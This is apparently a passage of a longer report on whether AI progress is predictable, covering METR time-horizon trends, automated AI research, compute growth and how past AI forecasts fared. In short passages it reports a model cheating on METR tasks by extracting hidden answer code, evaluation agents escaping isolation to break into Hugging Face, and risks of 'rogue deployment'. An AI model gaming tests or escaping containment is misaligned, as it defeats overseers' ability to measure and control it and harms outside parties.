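### AI 2040

That work appeared in July 2026, when Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the group's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement describes the new scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, though one plausible enough to aim for. This time, the year in the title is the date to which governments in the scenario delay superintelligence, which would otherwise arrive in 2030.

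The scenario begins much like AI 2027. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States then makes only good decisions, while every other country behaves as the authors think it really would, including by cheating when that benefits it. In the late 2020s the American president proposes joint regulation to China. The two countries take control of the supply of AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. They then let AI improve within a shared limit and pause in the mid-2030s, when it roughly matches the greatest human experts. Those systems spend years working on how to make more powerful AI safe before anyone builds superintelligence.

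The authors also reject an indefinite pause because treaties collapse, because improving technology would eventually let someone train dangerous AI on a few hidden machines, and because China could be secretly using the missing 1.5% of chips. They estimate that a secret project of that size would need more than ten years to produce a decisive advantage, which is one reason the plan aims to finish within a decade or two.

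AI 2040 is therefore a conditional forecast. Its authors think the rest could plausibly follow if the United States acted this way. If Washington never proposes the deal, that won't show that they misjudged China's response. The condition is also open to doubt. One reader replied to the announcement that politicians may not accept the authors' picture of a race to superintelligence by 2028. If they did, the reader added, the government might take over the AI companies, an outcome the reader could not find in the scenario.

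## What could make the path predictable?

The AI 2027 team was most confident about the part of its scenario that extended existing trends. Steady trends are the usual reason for thinking AI's path is predictable, but people give three others. The leading companies all have reason to automate their research. Growth in computing power will probably have to slow around 2030, which may make the years before then unusually important. And some people think the outcome can be predicted even though the route can't.

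### Trends in what AI can do

The most widely quoted trend is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the task takes humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the agent's 50% horizon as the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

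A two-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time across tasks that take people two hours. It doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours, or that it has an even chance on every such task. METR put GPT-5's horizon at two hours and 17 minutes. It found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

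Horizons have doubled at fairly regular intervals since 2019. METR found that this exponential pattern fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or an accelerating, hyperbolic curve. But growth has probably sped up. In a January update to its method, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

The research group Epoch AI publishes a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. No single benchmark tracks progress for long, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. The index combines many benchmarks by estimating how hard each one is and how capable each model is, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared on one scale. Epoch puts growth at 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's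 *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

The two measures agree well. Naam reports that, among the models METR has tested, about five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, horizons would double every 130 days, and at 16.4 points, every 111 days. But this agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both measures rely heavily on tasks that a computer can grade.

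In March 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and estimated that its horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. A horizon of 2,000 hours would cover tasks that take a skilled person about a year of work, and getting there from 16 hours takes about seven doublings. The table extends the trend to show when that would happen at three doubling speeds, and how the date changes if the true starting point was at either end of METR's interval.

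| Time per doubling | From 55 hours | From 16 hours | From 8.5 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 89 days (METR's trend since 2024) | June 2027 | November 2027 | February 2028 |
| Four months | December 2027 | mid-2028 | late 2028 |
| 207 days (close to the trend since 2019) | February 2029 | early 2030 | September 2030 |

The choice of speed moves the date by more than two years. The starting point matters less, but still moves it by eight months at the fastest speed and about a year and a half at the slowest. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so every date in the table depends on a part of the curve that nobody has measured properly.

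Christiano expects trends like this to continue because many people are working hard on them. In late 2021, he, Ajeya Cotra, Carl Shulman and Yudkowsky discussed whether AI would follow the pattern of other technologies. Cotra explained Christiano's view that a new technology usually first appears as a poor prototype and has large effects only after years of investment. Quantities that many people are trying to improve, such as the cost of flying a mile, tend to change smoothly along the way. Shulman added that when thousands or millions of people contribute ideas, their successes and failures largely average out. He therefore thought a sudden leap from one secret algorithm deserved "a big probability penalty".

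Yudkowsky replied that the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew and earlier machines didn't. He added that historians could later fit that flight into a grand story about travel, but the story wouldn't have helped anyone predict it. Cotra answered that AI's equivalent of the first flight had already happened, perhaps with the image-recognition system AlexNet in 2012, and that the long period of investment was under way.

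Yudkowsky allowed that people can sometimes forecast from a graph, but only if the graph is steady, they know what a given threshold on it means, and the threshold is fairly close compared with the length of the graph so far. Time horizons have been fairly steady, but the threshold is not especially close. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes in March 2023, so horizons doubled about eight times in the next three years, and the table adds another seven doublings. The bigger problem is that nobody knows what horizon AI would need to take over AI research. It could be 200 hours or 20,000, a difference of more than six doublings.

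### How solid the trend is

METR treats its estimate of how long each task takes a human as exact, although the estimate may come from only a few successful attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

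The doubling time is more reliable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount raises or lowers the whole line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. Such an error might arise if METR's stronger professionals did the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this. Of METR's 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, only five have measured human times.

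The choice of tasks also affects the slope. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models' time horizons rose through most of this easy range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was an hour. Some of the fast growth in those years may therefore reflect the tasks more than the models, which is a reason to doubt the fastest row of the table.

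Models can also score well without doing the work. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

The trend is much slower when models have to answer without first writing out their reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that models such as GPT-5.5 have a horizon of roughly three minutes under these conditions, and that the frontier horizon has doubled only about once a year since 2019. Long written reasoning and tool use probably account for much of the difference, and nobody knows how much more progress either can bring.

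*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes METR's newest tests, which include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on checkable tasks is still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models are weaker where the work needs judgement. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI could therefore reach a 2,000-hour time horizon on checkable tasks and still need people to decide what to investigate.

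An exponential curve and the early part of an S-shaped curve look almost the same. METR doesn't fit an S-curve because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. The trend is good evidence about the next doubling or two, but it can't show where growth will stop.

### The incentive to automate research

An AI company that automates programming can run more experiments with the same staff. If it then automates research, it gets better models sooner, and those models can do still more research. Every leading developer can see these advantages, and any that ignores them risks falling behind. The companies may therefore follow the same sequence whichever of them is ahead, which would make the order of events predictable even if we couldn't predict which company would lead or when each step would happen.

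Whether this feedback loop sustains itself depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose that AI does all of a company's research and the company has a fixed number of chips. If it doubles the efficiency of its AI, it can do twice as much research. But the easiest improvements come first, so the next doubling will need more research than the last. Suppose the first doubling took 12 months:

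| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Length of the next three doublings | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times | 9, 6.8 and 5.1 months | Progress accelerates |
| 2 times | 12, 12 and 12 months | Progress stays exponential |
| 2.5 times | 15, 18.8 and 23.4 months | Progress slows |

The loop accelerates only if the research needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two. In the top row, efficiency would in theory become infinite after 48 months, because 12 + 9 + 6.75 and so on adds up to 48. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth and note that in finite systems something usually slows it long before then, which produces an S-curve. They don't know when growth would slow with automated AI research, because companies have only just begun to automate it.

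The table also assumes that AI can do every part of the research. Thomas Kwa of METR has analysed what happens when it can't, using assumptions that some of his colleagues dispute. If researchers spend half their time on coding and half on work that AI can't speed up, making the coding ten times as fast would make the research only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would at most double the speed of the research.

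The best evidence that the loop has started is the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic and tentatively credited mostly to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts the overall speed-up on well-defined tasks at 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. He adds that bottlenecks, errors in the estimates or a decision to stop, among other things, could prevent it.

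METR was more cautious. Anthropic's staff told METR's researchers that AI mostly assisted people and seldom contributed fully autonomously, though there were signs that this would change soon. METR said that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speed-up look larger than it is. But its estimate of the speed-up could also be too low if companies later automated more of their research. METR wasn't confident in its finding that there was no major bottleneck, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

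Naam also gives reasons to doubt that AI was the main cause. He says that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but Anthropic could also have spent more on staff, data and experiments. Even if AI did cause the whole speed-up, one measurement can't show whether the loop will sustain itself or progress will settle at the faster pace.

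OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents succeed at real internal research tasks. On tasks that take people two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. In both months, doubling the task length lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points. If that holds for somewhat shorter and longer tasks, the task length at which agents reach a given success rate grew about fourfold in seven months, doubling about every three and a half months.

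That is close to the benchmark trend, and seems to conflict with the much slower growth Naam found at OpenAI. But his figures are for 80% success and cover only June to October. Agents may be getting better at long tasks much faster than they're becoming reliable at short ones. The success rates may also be misleading, because OpenAI's staff could have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved.

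The agents are also much better at some parts of research than others. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. iXBT reports that OpenAI's researchers told the company the main ideas behind its recent models still came mostly from people, though one said an agent had suggested important ones. If Kwa's bottleneck exists, it is probably in this kind of work. The same survey contains a hint that AI can't easily replace computing power either. To keep their coding agents for three months, the typical researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff but only 30% of its computing power.

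Shared incentives make it likely that companies will try to automate programming and then research, but they don't make it likely that the loop will accelerate. Companies also don't always follow these incentives. For example, several unexpectedly paused work in 2026.

The feedback loop also undermines simple extrapolation, because a forecaster can't be confident in both a steady trend and an accelerating loop. If the loop accelerates, doubling times will keep getting shorter and the dates in the first table will be too late. If doubling times stay constant, any help from AI is only making up for the growing difficulty of research.

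### A slowdown in computing power

Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on AI hardware is growing 2.5-fold a year. It can't keep growing that fast for much longer. At this rate, an industry that started by spending $100 billion a year would spend $3.9 trillion a year after four years and about $150 trillion after eight, more than the whole world now produces in a year.

If AI becomes transformative mainly because companies keep using more computing power, transformative AI should be most likely to arrive while computing power is growing fastest. Suppose that, if it hasn't arrived already, it has a 15% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2030 and a 4% chance in each later year. These invented numbers give the following distribution.

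| Period | Probability of arrival |
| --- | --- |
| 2027–2030 | 48% |
| 2031–2040 | 17% |
| After 2040, or never | 35% |

This describes two paths rather than a single early one. In one, companies scale up present methods and succeed before 2031, with much the same companies and governments in charge as today. In the other, scaling falls short, investors become more cautious, and AI becomes transformative only after years of slower growth or a new invention. The median is 2032, but the chance that transformative AI arrives in that particular year is only about 2%. A scenario set in 2032 because it is the median would therefore describe a relatively unlikely world between the two main ones.

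If several more years of rapid scaling hadn't produced transformative AI by 2030, that should also make people more doubtful that present methods are enough. The estimated yearly chance of it arriving would then fall because of both this doubt and slower growth.

The invented numbers may overstate the slowdown. If spending levelled off but hardware and algorithms kept improving at the rates Genewein and colleagues give, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year instead of about 11-fold, and progress that now takes 12 months would take about 19. If the yearly chance of transformative AI fell in the same proportion, from 15% to about 9%, the chance of it arriving in the 2030s would be 33% instead of 17%. We would then have much less reason to expect a crucial period before 2031 and a long wait afterwards. But the slowdown would be sharper if researchers needed ever more computing power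 to discover better algorithms.

The date is uncertain too. Genewein and colleagues think the present pace might continue until at least the end of the decade, which would multiply effective compute by about 1,000. They consider it equally possible that present methods will reach their limits by then. Automated research could make up for slower growth in spending if it produces better algorithms quickly enough.

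### A known end and an unknown route

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can predict how a contest with superintelligent AI would end without predicting how it would unfold. They compare this to an amateur's game against a strong chess engine. The amateur can be almost certain that the engine will win but can't predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as it does.

The chess example shows that this kind of confidence can be reasonable. It also fits what Yudkowsky has said about AI before it reaches human level. In a 2021 conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had predicted which abilities AI would have before AGI. Yudkowsky couldn't think of any notable predictions, and said he couldn't get such things from his model except in "a rare flash of predictability". On this view, a forecaster can be sure about the end without knowing which company will lead or what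 its AI will be able to do next year.

People trust chess engines because they have seen them win. Players and engines have played an enormous number of games under the same rules, and their ratings predict results well. A player rated 800 points above an opponent should score about 99% of the available points. There are no recorded contests between people and superintelligent AI from which to calculate such a figure.

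Chess also has features that the AI case may lack. It has exactly two sides with opposite aims, neither can change the rules, and both have agreed to play. With AI, people might decide not to build the stronger player, build several systems that keep each other in check, or succeed in giving it aims that don't conflict with theirs. Yudkowsky and Soares argue against relying on these possibilities, but their arguments are about how people build AI and what it will want, and don't come from the chess analogy. The analogy supports the narrower claim that if a far more capable opponent exists and wants to win, one can predict the result without knowing its exact plan.

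Christiano's objection applies here too, because other people doubt the regularities behind Yudkowsky's forecasts. Both sides accept that the chess engine is strong. But if someone doubts that AI will suddenly become far more capable, or that its aims will conflict with people's, comparing it to a chess engine assumes the point in dispute.

Ngo and Yudkowsky's conversation shows how hard such a dispute is to settle. Yudkowsky thought human history had contained thresholds, such as the arrival of language or culture, after which abilities grew quickly, and that the history of AI would probably contain some too. Ngo expected fewer sharp changes in AI's impact because people would do whatever AI couldn't yet do. He also thought the human leap came partly from a cultural shift that training AI wouldn't repeat.

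Bets might have helped, but Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding any. Christiano offered to bet on almost any quantity. Cotra suggested taking a set of performance measures and betting on how many would depart from their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky was pessimistic about agreeing on terms, partly because he also expected measurable trends to continue in the short run. Two people can therefore expect the next few years to go much the same way and still disagree completely about the end, so good short-term forecasts wouldn't show which of them was right.

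Yudkowsky and Soares predict an end state that many different paths could reach. Even if they are right, their argument doesn't identify a single expected path.

### How much of the path this settles

| Argument | What it makes more predictable | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady trends | Progress on checkable tasks over the next doubling or two | What level of ability is transformative, and whether judgement keeps up |
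| Shared incentives | That companies try to automate programming, then research | Whether the feedback loop accelerates, and who leads |
| Slower growth in computing power | That the years before about 2031 deserve extra weight | Whether AI arrives then or after a long delay |
| A known end | The outcome, if its assumptions about AI hold | The date, the order of events and nearly everything else about the route |

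The four arguments bear mainly on three of the six main branch points: which work AI takes over first, whether automated research speeds up progress, and whether present methods are enough. They provide much less evidence about how fast firms will adopt AI, how many developers will be in the lead, and whether companies or governments will hold development back. Suppose the arguments made a forecaster 90% sure of each of the first three answers, but the forecaster was only 60% sure of each of the others. If the answers were independent, the first three would have a combined probability of about 73%, but the complete path would have a probability of about 16%.

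## How have forecasts of AI's path turned out?

The best-known forecasts that follow a single path have described the technology fairly well but the politics badly. Forecasts that spread their probability widely have mostly centred it on dates that were too late. Both kinds got the order of events partly wrong. So far, they can be checked only for the years before AI takes over AI research, which is the period forecasters disagree about least.

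### What 2026 Looks Like

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story with a section for each year from 2022 to 2026. He wrote it one year at a time, much as his team later wrote AI 2027. In *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), an outside reader checked 35 predictions from the story's first three years.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
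| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 |

A grader judged just over half of Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions correct, but the share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The grader spent only about an hour on the task and relied mostly on intuition. Some of the predictions were easy, such as hype building in 2022. Others were hard to make in 2021, such as the prediction that by 2023 AI companies would earn back their training costs within about a year. Kokotajlo's estimate of the computing power used in 2024's largest training run was also close.

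Collier (2026) went through the essay with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo had foreseen that text predictors would become chatbots, that chatbots would then reason by writing notes to themselves, and that agents would follow. He says he was lucky to get the exact years. But he wrongly expected companies to build agents by training language models to play games such as Diplomacy. They used problems in mathematics, coding and web research instead. He would have avoided that error if he had predicted only the steps and not the method.

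Most of the other misses were about society or industry. Kokotajlo expected a flood of AI propaganda that would split liberals and conservatives into separate online worlds, and he expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage by 2024. He also expected some events later than they happened. Astral Codex Ten notes that he predicted US restrictions on chip exports to China for mid-2024 and AI's first win against people at Diplomacy for 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also underestimated chatbots, whose growth he thought would slow in 2024.

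Graders don't always agree on whether a prediction came true. Kokotajlo predicted that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024. The outside grader considered this one of his most impressive successes, but Collier pointed out that companies did train some bigger models that year. Taken as a single claim, Kokotajlo's story was false by the end of its first year, but it was still a good rough guide to what the technology would do next.

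### How fast is AI 2027 coming true?

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in its own scenario, AI 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each measurable quantity a "pace of progress", where 100% means that reality has kept up with the scenario and 50% means that it is moving half as fast. For example, if a quantity takes 18 months to reach a level that the scenario had it reaching in 12, its pace is about 67%.

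The team averaged these figures within categories and then across them, which gave 58–66%, or roughly 65% overall. It grouped them first because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considered less informative than what AI can do. That is reasonable, but weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The accuracy of individual predictions also varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace predicted by a central version of the team's 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace shown in the team's originally published graph, which contained an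 error.

The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the graders explained on the blog Second Thoughts that this mostly reflects a revised estimate of the starting level. When the team wrote AI 2027, METR hadn't yet published its trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down, so the team's estimate for early 2025 was too high. By the end of 2025, the team thought the speed-up had only reached the level AI 2027 started from. A grade calculated from that level will be close to zero even if the speed-up grew exactly as fast as predicted.

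By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace at 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. The two gradings measure somewhat different things, so this doesn't necessarily mean that reality was catching up. They had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress had been surprisingly slow, and had split the estimate of AI's effect on research into separate figures for public and internal models.

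Measuring progress as a pace assumes that events are following the scenario's path, so it can't show whether they have left it. AI 2027 gave its leading company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but the team put the real lead at zero to two months. In the scenario, China consolidates its AI projects in mid-2026. Lifland and colleagues saw no sign of this, and also thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were less secure than the fictional company was by then. But Chinese models were about four months behind the best American ones, fairly close to the scenario's six months.

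More recent assessments are mixed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts of the past 18 months. AI 2027 projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But Naam found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly than AI 2027 projected. Both findings can be true, because customers may pay a great deal for agents that still fail at much of their work.

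Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027 in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, another well-known single-path forecast. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade. This error affects the essay's whole account of international competition, which again suggests that single-path forecasts are weaker on politics than on technology.

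### A gold medal in mathematics

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on, but they recorded one clear disagreement, over whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In early 2022, Christiano wrote down his own probability as below 8% and Yudkowsky's as above 16%. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold.

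Yudkowsky had given this outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano had. If those probabilities followed from the two men's views, someone who had given the views equal weight should now give Yudkowsky's at least 67%. Someone who had given Yudkowsky's view 10% should now give it at least 18%.

But their numbers follow only loosely from their wider views. Christiano expects AI to improve smoothly, and Yudkowsky expects sudden jumps at some thresholds. Google DeepMind's systems came within one point of a gold medal in 2024, so the result a year later looks more like fast, steady progress than a jump. It shows that Christiano underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics, but it is weak evidence about whether progress is smooth. Yudkowsky thought gold by 2025 might well not happen, so he didn't predict it outright.

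Older results, such as DeepMind's wins at Go, hadn't settled their dispute either, because they disagreed about what to compare the results with. In a September 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's Go programs were five or six years ahead of the previous trend, then raised this to ten. He still didn't consider this strong evidence, because so few people had worked on Go before. Yudkowsky suspected that people who like smooth graphs can usually find a measure that produces one.

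The Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts the same Olympiad question in its 2022 tournament. On average, the AI experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold by 2025. The superforecasters, who had the best general forecasting records, gave the lowest average probability, 2.3%.

### Broad forecasts in the wrong place

Forecasters missed more than the Olympiad result. Across four questions about AI progress in the tournament, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of only 9.7%, and AI experts 24.6%. Even a wide distribution can give the actual outcome very little probability if its centre is far from that outcome.

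Todd joined the institute's continuing panel in August 2025 and reports similar errors in its forecasts. He was more optimistic than most of the panel about AI's progress on both the mathematics and programming benchmarks in the table, so the typical forecasts were further off than his.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
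| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

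Todd says he erred partly because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or slow to the older trend. His forecasts often fell halfway between the two trends, but progress stayed on the faster one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step, though on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Forecasters sometimes overestimate progress, though. In a survey about 2025, respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. But they predicted only about half of the AI companies' combined revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their views much after overshooting. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic output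 or employment. Their errors depend on what they are forecasting, so moving every date earlier wouldn't fix them.

In Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI, a single estimate shifted the whole distribution. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train such a system, spread her probability over a very wide range of answers, and projected when somebody could afford it. In a retrospective quoted in the LessWrong comments on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Alexander finds that she was close on spending and on the price of computing. But she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was nearer 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to 3.7-fold and 243-fold improvements. Cotra had said she was least sure of this input.

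### The predicted order of milestones

Most evaluations of AI forecasts measure whether the dates were right, but testing a predicted path also requires checking whether the order was right. The best evidence comes from a 2016 survey by AI Impacts researchers, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The survey covered the future of AI, including when it would reach 32 specific milestones. The 352 respondents, 21% of those invited, were machine-learning researchers who had published at one of two leading conferences.

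Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the researchers' answers with events up to 2023 and found the dates surprisingly good. The researchers had been too early on six milestones and too late on another six, and only one result fell outside their 90% intervals. Levermore (2023) reached a similar verdict in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. The researchers scored 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. They would have scored 0.26 if their dates had been later by a factor of 1.5, and 0.29 if they had been sooner by the same factor.

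They did worse on the order of the milestones. They expected AI to reach eight of them by the middle of 2021, but by Alexander's grading in 2023 it had reached only four of those. It had also already reached six of the 15 they expected in 2026. These errors partly cancelled out, so the overall timing looked better than the order. The table shows the median dates for some of the milestones, from this survey and a repeat in 2022.

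| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beat the best players at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
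| Prove new theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | Apparently by 2026 |

In the most striking case, the last row, researchers in 2016 expected AI to learn to fold laundry more than 40 years before it could do publishable mathematics. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though mathematicians may need several years to validate the proof, and that it had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. As recently as December 2024, the median researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 expected a comparable result in about 2054.

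The 2022 panel did badly on timing as well. By the time Alexander checked, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all sooner than the panel expected and eight of them outside its 90% intervals. AI had reached at least three before the survey began, and ChatGPT reached five others within three months, although the panel had expected them to take four to ten years. The order in which the panel expected AI to master the tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

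Alexander suspects that many respondents give roughly the same number of years whenever somebody asks. If he is right, the 2016 panel was partly lucky. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical predicted date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had kept giving the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to the same date. The release of ChatGPT didn't change the answers much. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the 2023 survey's dates for the same 32 tasks were on average only one year earlier than the 2022 survey's, and 11 of the 32 had moved later.

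The 2016 survey also asked AI researchers about the automation of AI research, one of the main branch points. Depending on where they had studied, respondents expected AI to be able to take over truck driving in 10 to 13 years, surgery in 31 to 46 years, and AI research in 80 to 124 years. On the fast path, AI takes over AI research long before surgery. AI has taken over neither yet, but METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI research, which respondents placed near the end, may be among the first jobs to change substantially.

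### The surprises of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September the Associated Press reported a further pause in training OpenAI's latest models. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

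Kokotajlo's 2021 essay contains neither a break-in nor a pause of this kind. AI 2027 has versions of both, but they come later and in a different order. Its agents become skilled hackers in late 2025, but no model attacks an outside company on its own in 2026. In early 2027, its researchers find that a model could probably break into servers and copy itself if it escaped. The committee votes on a slowdown only in October 2027. The real pauses came more than a year earlier, before AI had fully automated programming, and were the companies' own choice.

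AI 2027 covered the right kinds of event, which could have helped readers prepare. But it didn't allow for a serious incident leading companies to stop work as early as 2026. In the scenario, competition overrides almost everything else until late 2027, but in 2026 concern about the incident outweighed it for a few weeks.

People who studied existing systems came closer to predicting the break-in than forecasters working on timelines, who had little warning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, says that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. This was a judgement about present danger and gave no date. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, recorded its episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) on 3 July, just over a week before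 the break-in, and later added a note that the episode didn't cover the attack.

### One big idea or many?

The political scientist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of whether it helps to reason from a single view of the world. From the 1980s to 2003, he collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. A typical question asked for the probability that a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. He also used a questionnaire to place the experts on a scale from "hedgehogs", who explain a great deal with one big idea, to "foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily.

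In Tetlock's study, foxes forecast better than hedgehogs. Hedgehogs gave more extreme probabilities than their accuracy justified, and did worst on long-range questions in their own field. But foxes didn't do very well either. Grace and colleagues note that the experts in the study were less accurate than crude statistical extrapolation.

The record on AI is closer to the reverse of what this suggests about forecasters who rely on a single picture of AI's path. Superforecasters, whose methods most resemble the foxes', underestimated AI the most, while some of the most successful forecasts came from people committed to the idea that larger models would keep getting much more capable. Collier, who describes herself as a moderate by instinct, concedes that the "crazy bullish futurists" have so far done better on AI than the sensible moderates.

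The two findings don't really conflict. Tetlock compared averages over hundreds of people whose different big ideas couldn't all have been right. In AI, one big idea has worked for about a decade, so the people who held it did well on many questions. Crude extrapolation also beat Tetlock's experts, and several of the successful AI forecasts consisted largely of extending trends. We can't tell from the AI record whether those forecasters would notice in time if the trends broke.

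### Remembered successes

People remember "What 2026 Looks Like" because so much of it came true. If 100 people each wrote a detailed story about the next five years, and each story had a 5% chance of being about as accurate as this one by luck, we should expect five such successes, with a 99% chance of at least one. We don't know how many similar stories were written in 2021 and forgotten.

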